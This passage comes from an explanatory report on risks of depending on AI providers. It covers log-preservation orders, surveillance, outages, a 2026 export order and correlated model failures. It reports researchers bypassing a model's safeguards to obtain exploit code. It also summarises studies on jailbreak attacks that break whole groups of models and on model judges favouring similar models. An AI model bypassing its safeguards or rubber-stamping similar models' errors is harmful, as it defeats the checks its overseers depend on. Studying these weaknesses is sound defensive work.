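That month, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts and most API customers. When a user deleted a chat, it still disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI had to keep it. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

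The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep new logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers named. Lightcap writes that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the archive, which covers April to September 2025.

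The second dispute was about handing over conversations to the publishers. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million conversations in July 2025 and accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and supply only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. They relied on how small the sample was compared with OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who may see the material and for what purpose. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily.

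The sample is less small from a user's point of view. If OpenAI drew it evenly from 40 billion conversations, each conversation had a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. Someone with 1,000 conversations would have a 39 percent chance that at least one was included:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.39

Removing names does not make every chat anonymous, since a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify a patient. But in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), lawyers called the danger almost non-existent in the copyright case, because only the publishers' lawyers and experts may study the data and they have no reason to look for individuals. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, blamed the data collection itself: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data".

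In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it had a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and recently discovered, which suggests that even OpenAI did not know everything it stored.

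The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order, and hid its ability to search the rest. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attack on its users' privacy. Deleting a chat protects the person who wrote it but can also destroy evidence against the company that deletes it, so a company's privacy claims deserve some suspicion when its own conduct is on trial.

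OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that at the start of November, the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

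For users, the preservation order matters more than the copyright result. One judge suspended deletion for hundreds of millions of people for about four months, in a dispute to which they were not parties. If the same people had been spread evenly over a thousand services, an order against one service would have affected a thousandth as many.

### When lawful access serves intruders

An archive or search tool built for lawful use is also valuable to spies. For example, a 1994 US law requires phone companies to build networks that allow court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, US investigators found that hackers working for China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into major American telecommunications companies. That December, the White House counted at least nine such companies.

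In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and got into the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers also copied information about wiretaps and other surveillance that American courts had ordered. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

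Critics of built-in access often cite this case, and it partly supports their argument. The hackers seem to have entered mainly through stolen passwords and known flaws in network equipment, so the wiretap systems did not cause the break-in. But those systems made information much easier to find by gathering it in one place. After the intrusions, CISA advised senior officials to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which keeps the operator from reading messages. The FBI, however, had complained for years that such encryption obstructs its investigations.

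An AI operator holds comparable collections. OpenAI's archive from 2025 includes chats that people tried to delete, which a blackmailer might value more than ordinary ones. A thief would also want the list of accounts under investigation and the operator's internal tools for searching conversations.

Intruders can misuse the request process without breaking into the operator. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who sent forged police emergency requests. OpenAI's low approval rate for emergency requests in late 2025 is reassuring, though it may only mean that most of the requests were weak. OpenAI receives all government requests through a portal run by another company, Kodex, and a stolen police login there could make a false request look genuine.

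### Targeted disclosure and mass surveillance

In targeted disclosure, an agency names a suspect, gets a warrant and receives that person's chats. Mass surveillance means collecting or searching everyone's records to find suspects. The published figures cover targeted disclosure. Even at the top of the reported range, OpenAI's national security requests affected no more than 249 accounts in half a year.

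In a reverse search, the police know what someone typed and want to know who typed it. Abdalla describes a US case in which a ChatGPT user told an undercover officer about specific prompts, and the government asked OpenAI to identify the account. The request was narrow, made in a child abuse investigation, and it worked. But a request for everyone who had asked about a particular protest or about abortion pills would use the same technique. The risk of a reverse search depends on how many innocent people it is likely to include and whether a judge considers that number beforehand.

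The operator's safety checks scan nearly everybody's messages, although few people ever read them. This scanning is as broad as mass surveillance, but it doesn't have the usual consequences as long as the operator keeps the results to itself and does nothing worse than block accounts. A government could demand the same scanning for its own purposes, and the operator would already have the software.

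Until recently, mass surveillance was limited by the number of people available to read what it collected. According to EFF, ChatGPT's traffic is over a billion messages a day. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take nearly 350,000 people working eight hours a day, but a language model could do it without human readers.

It would also make many mistakes. Suppose that 100 of a billion daily messages reveal a real plan for violence, and that a model finds 99 of them but wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. The model would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one flagged message in 100 would be a real threat. Operators do ban some users by mistake. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of violations, and reversed 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed. Being wrongly suspected by a government can harm a person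 much more than losing access to a chatbot.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought publicly over the prospect of AI doing this reading for a government. In 2025, the department had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the company refused.

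Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He supported lawful intelligence work against foreign targets but objected that American law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and contacts from data brokers without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, but AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, for the whole population.

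The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The department mainly objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces may operate. Unlike an elected government, a supplier's executives do not answer to voters and courts.

Anthropic and the department meant different things by "surveillance". Anthropic's clause would have placed no new limits on the department if mass surveillance is already illegal in every form. But if agencies may legally buy and combine commercial data, as Amodei argued, a promise to obey the law would permit much of what he feared. Amodei was right that such purchases are common and that the law restricts them only loosely. The department had the better argument about who should set the rules in the long run, but Congress had not set them.

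On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*), a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order and the designation on 26 March, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law, giving more weight to the military's needs in wartime than to the company's financial losses. Neither interim decision settled whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal. By June, Reuters was reporting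 signs that the dispute was easing in parts of the government.

A supplier's refusal does little to stop a customer that can go elsewhere. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day of the break, and soon added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. A single dominant supplier's refusal would be harder to get around, but its consent would give the government a tool already connected to much of the country's email, documents and medical notes. In either case, outsiders would struggle to check whether an agency was keeping to the contract, because the work is classified. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced tools, training and expertise for the public bodies that supervise such work. Those bodies can demand secret records that no customer or journalist will see, but if they learn their methods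 from a supplier, they need some other way to examine that supplier.

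## Outages, government orders and plans for leaving a provider

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was about what a customer may do with a model. In June 2026, another department caused the company to withdraw two of its newest models from every customer. A fault at the provider or one of its suppliers can also interrupt service. These outages usually last hours rather than weeks, but they also come without warning.

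### The Cloudflare fault of November 2025

Cloudflare delivers web pages for other companies, blocks attacks on their sites and checks whether visitors are human. On 18 November 2025 much of it stopped working, and ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the many services affected.

Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) traces the failure to routine maintenance. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database to make access safer. Every five minutes, a query to that database produced a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the software that read it had room for 200. After the change, the query returned duplicates, the file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of falling back on the previous file. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network within minutes because attackers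 change their tactics quickly, so the bad version spread just as fast.

Errors on Cloudflare's network began shortly before 11:30, and engineers spent about two hours investigating other explanations. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the file it produced was sometimes good and sometimes bad. As a result, the network recovered and then failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, went down at the same time by coincidence, and this strengthened the suspicion. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06.

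Customers had trouble steering their visitors around Cloudflare. The control panel mostly worked, but its login page used Cloudflare's own test for human visitors, which had failed, so most people who were not already logged in could not get in. When the test came back, so many people tried to log in that the panel slowed down. Customers should therefore have a way to leave a provider that does not depend on that provider's systems.

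Some customers saw no errors. They were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but scored every visitor as a bot. Websites that blocked bots would have turned real people away while appearing to work normally.

### Three chatbots down at once

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records and found 93 minutes in which all three had problems. Claude and Grok started failing within minutes of each other, at around 13:25 UTC. OpenAI reported trouble at 14:43, and all three companies had restored service by 17:07. The faults also affected coding tools and the interfaces that other companies' software uses, so a business that used ChatGPT as its backup for Claude could have lost both at once.

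OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error. SpaceXAI, the new name of Grok's maker xAI, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic said it had found the cause of an "infrastructure issue" and deployed a fix, but it named no outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. In these statements, SpaceXAI did not explain what broke in Memphis, and Anthropic did not specify which infrastructure it meant. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, so it is unclear whether a rival was renting machines in Memphis.

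Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare had reported no major fault at the time. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident, and none appears in the public incident history of its cloud service.

The timing looks suspicious, but it is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. Suppose each of the three services fails once a week for three hours, independently of the others. That makes 156 failures a year. The chance that both other services are already down when one fails is (3/168)², since a week has 168 hours. The expected number of triple failures is then

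156 × (3/168)² ≈ 0.05 per year

or one in 20 years. But faults probably cluster in working hours, when traffic peaks and engineers release changes. If they all fell within the same 40 hours of the week, the expected number would be

156 × (3/40)² ≈ 0.9 per year

or nearly one a year. The failure rates are invented, and different ones would give different answers. Without the real rates and a fuller account from the companies, nobody outside them can tell a coincidence from a shared fault.

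One outage can also help cause another. If all of Anthropic's business customers switched to other suppliers at once, those suppliers would have to handle about 2.2 times their usual load (1/0.45, taking Anthropic's 55 percent of spending as a rough measure of its traffic), and few companies keep that much expensive hardware idle. OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour after the other two, which would fit a rush of displaced users, but OpenAI gave a different explanation.

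### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

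The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Customers got almost no notice. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which had been its newest model for general use until that week.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The administration said it feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards in this way, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government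 standoff* (2026).

Anthropic answered that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to sell shares and had a strong reason to play the problem down. It says, however, that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

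Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that others suspected the administration was punishing the company again after the surveillance dispute. He also quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. More than one of these explanations could be true, and a customer can't plan around any of them.

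On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the order. For customers who use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic promised only to restore it as quickly as possible.

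Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July.

The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The same order against a model that businesses had built on for a year would have done far more damage. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular leading AI model. Switching to another American supplier may not avoid the risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*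 (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Which fallback would have worked

The table shows what a business that relied on one of the affected AI services could have used instead.

| Fallback | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Three chatbots, September 2026 | US order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the main service was gone | About 3 hours | Up to 3 hours 37 minutes, with 93 minutes of overlap | A little over 18 days |
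| Another model from the same company | Little help, since the fault blocked the way to the company | Unreliable, since several models failed | Yes |
| A model from another large company | Only if its service did not also use Cloudflare | Not during the overlap, if both were among the three | Yes |
| An open-weight model on the business's own machines | Yes, if staff did not reach it through Cloudflare | Yes | Yes |
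| Doing the work by hand | Yes | Yes | Only with enough staff for nearly three weeks |

Short and long outages require different preparations. For an outage of a few hours, a business needs either a substitute that is already running or people who can do the job, because the old supplier will be back before engineers can finish moving to a new one. Over several weeks, manual work becomes expensive, and even a substitute that takes two days to set up is worth having. Nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last, so a sensible plan begins with the manual procedure and sets a time, perhaps the end of the first day, to start preparing for a longer outage.

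### Why switching models is harder than switching an address

Sending requests to a different model can require changing only one line of code, especially through a gateway, but getting equally good work from that model usually takes much longer.

The hospital's vendor has probably spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model. Another model given the same instructions may write longer notes, or put the medication under a heading that the records system doesn't recognise. It may also refuse to summarise a consultation about an overdose because its filters classify the subject as dangerous.

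Differences between models matter more when the model can act. Models vary in how accurately they name a tool and fill in its fields, and in how readily they act without asking. If the old model always checked with the doctor before booking a follow-up, its replacement might book one without checking. Safety tests apply to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, so the old results are weak evidence about the new combination.

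Repeating those tests takes time. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95 percent sure that the substitute omits an allergy from fewer than one note in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no omission in *n* notes would be

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 notes. Staff would have to check that many notes on patients with allergies and find every one correct. At three minutes each, that is 150 hours of reading. Software could compare the allergies in the notes with those in the patients' records far more quickly, but a misleading summary of symptoms still needs a human reader. Nobody can do this during a three-hour outage. The vendor has to test the substitute beforehand, and again whenever either model changes.

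Rerouting work also requires legal checks. Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to review their data-handling restrictions, promises to customers and industry rules before switching, even to another Anthropic model. For example, the new service may store requests that the first provider did not keep.

### What an exit plan contains

An exit plan starts with an inventory of every AI component the organisation uses and the work that depends on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* explains that such lists are often incomplete because AI arrives inside a purchased product, or a team connects it to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the register. The hospital therefore has to ask its vendors which models, gateways and clouds they use. The entries need to be exact. In June, Greenberg Traurig told companies to look for aliases, names such as "latest" that can point to a different model from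 week to week, and for automatic rules that send a request elsewhere when a model fails. A vendor whose software always used Anthropic's newest model could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost it on Friday without anyone making a decision.

The inventory also has to record how replaceable each component is. *The AI Resilience Gap* distinguishes components that another model can replace, components whose work people or simpler software could do less well, and components with no alternative. The documentation assistant belongs in the second group as long as doctors can type their own notes. The paper's example of a component with no alternative is an AI system that monitors a bank's payments for fraud after the bank has scrapped its older rule-based software. The bank could have avoided this dependence by maintaining the old software.

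The plan then needs a substitute that the organisation has already used. Ticong suggests removing the main model from a workflow for a while and seeing whether employees can finish the same task without requesting new accounts, rewriting prompts or waiting for engineers. This drill finds expired passwords and missing permissions before a real outage. It should include a realistic volume of work, because a backup account with a small usage limit may pass a test with ten notes and fail with a thousand.

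The organisation must also hold its own copies of everything the substitute would need. For the assistant, that means the instructions to the model, the note templates, the descriptions of its tools, and a set of test consultations with notes that doctors have approved. These should be in formats that other products can read, and stored where the organisation can still reach them if the provider's service fails. Some things can't be moved, which creates the same kind of lock-in that kept businesses on Windows. A company that has fine-tuned a provider's closed model normally can't take the fine-tuned weights with it, but it can keep the training examples and use them on another model. An assistant's stored memory of its users may be equally hard to transfer.

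A plan to fall back on manual work has to name the people who will do it and give them practice. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a fallback on paper, without staff or training, is not a safeguard. If the hospital has dismissed its medical typists and a generation of doctors has never written a full note unaided, it will not have the staff to carry out its manual procedure. Keeping people in practice costs money every year for an event that may never happen, so managers will be tempted to cut it. The hospital can limit the cost by deciding which notes can wait and keeping only enough capacity for the urgent ones, such as those for emergency admissions.

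Somebody also needs the authority to start the plan when the model's quality drops, as well as when the service stops. A model that gets worse after an update still answers on time, much as Cloudflare's older software kept running while misclassifying every visitor. Monitoring that only checks for outages will miss this. The paper recommends setting a limit on errors in advance and testing the model regularly with questions whose answers are known. This is harder when the model is accessed through a provider's interface, because the version may change without notice.

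People improvise during an outage if they have no plan. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone had opened accounts "just for now" that were still in use. A doctor who turns to a personal chatbot account during an outage may likewise leave patient data there. An exit plan therefore also has to cover the return to the original provider, including closing temporary accounts and deleting data from the substitute.

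### Rules for critical suppliers in Europe

Finance has the most developed rules on this subject. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. According to the first annual report under the law, suppliers cause about a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

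DORA makes much of an exit plan compulsory for financial firms. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), another law firm's note, lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must cover, including the return and portability of data, the right to terminate, continuity after a disaster, audits and the use of subcontractors. Stricter terms apply when the service supports a critical function. The duties fall on the financial firm, which has to get its suppliers to agree, and a small bank has little leverage over a company the size of OpenAI.

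The law also lets the three EU financial supervisors directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. The supervisors select suppliers based on their importance to the financial system, their role in critical functions and how hard they would be to replace, using registers in which firms list their technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). These registers show how many institutions depend on the same company, which no single bank can see. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, data-centre operators and telecoms companies.

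Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, but there is no timetable. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud already deals with a supervised supplier, but that supervision covers Amazon's systems, not Anthropic's.

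The supervisors can demand information from a critical supplier, investigate it and inspect its premises. If it does not cooperate, they can impose daily fines. But they can only recommend remedies for the weaknesses they find. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. This threat is least credible for the suppliers that firms depend on most, because a suspension would cause the outage that the law exists to prevent.

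It is also unclear how far European supervisors can control American companies. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the supervisors' power over cloud providers may be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. In July 2026 the supervisors published a statement on managing the risks of leading AI models. It encourages financial firms to include AI components in their inventories and to prepare for several systems to fail at once, but Goodwin notes that it creates no new legal duties for the companies that make the models.

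Under Britain's separate regime, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them together. The rules date from January 2025 but bind a company only after its designation (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*), so they applied to no company for the first 18 months. The first four companies, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under supervision on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). Five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, followed in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

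Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but they are on the British list as cloud companies. Earlier in the year, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well (FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026)). A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers' AI was already present in 53 percent of the systems that matter most to financial firms (Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026)).

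British regulators have somewhat stronger powers than EU regulators. They set resilience rules for the services that designated companies provide to the financial sector, and they can direct those companies to act. As a last resort, they can restrict or prohibit the services, which would be as awkward to carry out as the EU's last resort. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate in overseeing the suppliers they share.

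International oversight is only advisory. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, has also identified concentration among AI suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk, according to *The AI Resilience Gap*. It can recommend that its members monitor this risk, but it has no authority over AI companies.

None of these bodies could have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026. A European supervisor can require a critical supplier to prepare for technical failures, but an American company still has to obey an American export order. A London bank worried about another such order would need a substitute outside the US government's reach, such as an open-weight model already on its own machines.

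The hospital can't rely on these regimes, because they protect the financial system. It may benefit when supervisors make a shared cloud provider more reliable, but nobody keeps a register of AI contracts for it to consult. It can still copy DORA's contract terms. A large vendor may refuse a single hospital that asks for a tested substitute and the return of its data, so hospitals would do better to negotiate together.

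## Using different models and suppliers

An exit plan usually names a second supplier to take over when the first one fails. The second supplier gives less protection the more often the same problem makes both fail. For example, the two services may rent machines in the same data centre, or their models may misread the same sentence because both were trained on the same text.

### Why independence matters more than the number of suppliers

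Suppose the hospital's assistant can use either of two model services, and each is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time (1% × 1%), which is less than an hour a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops them both, such as a fault at a company that carries traffic for the two of them. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, which they first used for backup equipment in nuclear power plants. If *p* is each service's chance of failure and *b* is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, the chance that both fail is about

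*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The term *bp* is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared term is the chance that two separate failures coincide. With *p* at 1 percent and *b* at 10 percent, the total is about 0.11 percent. Both services would then be down together for about nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as long as if they failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two suppliers both down | Three suppliers all down |
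|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Even if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, both services are down together for twice as long as they would be if their failures were independent. If 10 percent of failures have a common cause, adding a third supplier with the same weakness hardly helps, whereas halving that share would cut the joint downtime to 0.06 percent. A hospital with two suppliers therefore gains more from finding out what they share than from adding a third.

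The formula simplifies by assuming that a common cause always stops every supplier. The shared fraction also depends on the type of failure. A backup service in a separate cloud may almost never go down at the same time as the main one, but it can be useless against deception, because the same misleading sentence in a patient's letter may fool both models.

### Programs from separate teams

Before language models existed, engineers proposed having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so the majority output could still be correct when one version had an error. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions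 of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs.

Most of the programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two of them failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent. Using several versions could still be more reliable than using one, though by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

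The students shared no code or supplier. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives the usual explanation that people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. He also cites two 2026 experiments that repeated the test with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures.

### Mistakes that language models have in common

Language models have more in common than the students did, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

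Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more of the same mistakes, which suggests choosing a backup from a different company. But the larger and more accurate models, which a hospital would want, had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because good models agree whenever both are right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. In simplified form, their measure is

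(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 81.33 percent of the questions, nearly always because both are right. If they instead agree on 90 percent, the score is (0.9 − 0.8133)/(1 − 0.8133), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree no more than they would if their mistakes were independent, and 1 means they always agree.

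Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. A model used to supervise another may therefore approve a mistake that it would have made itself.

Part of the overlap may come from flaws in the tests. When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are both marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. Strong models make few real mistakes, so a few bad questions could affect their measured overlap a good deal. Giving the same wrong answer on a benchmark also doesn't necessarily mean that two models share a security weakness.

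### Counting the attacks that break a group of models

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared security weaknesses more directly, by counting how many attacks it takes to break most or all of a group of models. An attack here is a single altered input that makes a model give a wrong or harmful answer. The usual tests measure how often attacks succeed against one model, or how many models a single attack can break, but a real attacker can use several attacks.

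Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. A low value means the models have the same weaknesses.

For example, a group might have three models, A, B and C, where one known attack breaks both A and B and another breaks only C. Breaking all three models takes both attacks, so the robustness at that level is 2/3. Breaking two of the three takes only the first attack, so the robustness at that level is 1/3.

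Then somebody discovers an attack that breaks all three models. The robustness against losing the whole group drops from 2/3 to 1/3. No model has become easier to break individually, because an attack already existed for each. Separate safety tests of A, B and C could therefore give the same results as before, even though breaking all three now takes half the work.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They built three groups of 20 networks. In the first group, the networks differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. In the second, they also differed in training data and methods, and in the third, they differed in architecture as well. The third group needed clearly more attacks than the other two.

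The researchers then trained the 20 varied networks on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network, a process called distillation. Afterwards, an attacker needed substantially fewer attacks to break 85 percent of the group, although each network alone was about as hard to break as before. Distillation, which can also pass hidden traits from one language model to another, had given the different networks more weaknesses in common.

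The main experiments used language models and 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. The six-model group contained five Qwen models and one Llama. The eight-model group was more diverse, with models from five developers. The researchers trained each group on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
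|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The worse teacher differed between the two groups. DeepSeek-R1 had little effect on the six models and a large effect on the eight, while Opus had a large effect on the six and little on the eight. Breaking only half of a group was much easier, even before the training. It took an average of 1.2 attacks with the original six models, and almost exactly one after both rounds of training.

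These figures are upper-bound estimates. The search adds one attack at a time, each meant to break as many of the remaining models as possible. Even if it always found the best next attack, its total for six models could in theory be 2.8 times the true minimum (1 + ln 6). It may also miss attacks, so the real groups could be weaker than the table suggests. If the search works better on retrained models, part of the decline comes from the search rather than the models.

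Fine-tuning may also have weakened each model's refusals, which would lower the numbers even if the models gained no new shared weakness. In a separate group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent during training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, while the systemic measure at 85 percent coverage fell by 15 percent. So this weakening probably explains some of the drop, but not most of it. Training each model on a different teacher's answers for the same length of time would be a useful further test.

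The models were open-weight and small, with at most about 32 billion parameters, and the six-model group started from raw models without safety training. The search could also inspect the models' weights, which outsiders normally can't do with commercial services, and those services have filters around their models. The exact numbers therefore don't apply to the leading commercial models. The mechanism still gives customers a reason to ask which teacher's answers a supplier trained on, because two open-weight models from rival companies may have learned from the same teacher.

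### Shared suppliers behind separate products

A customer can't tell from the names on the contracts what two products have in common. Based on spending shares, two assistant vendors would have about a 41 percent chance of using the same model company. If they did, a single fault could stop both assistants.

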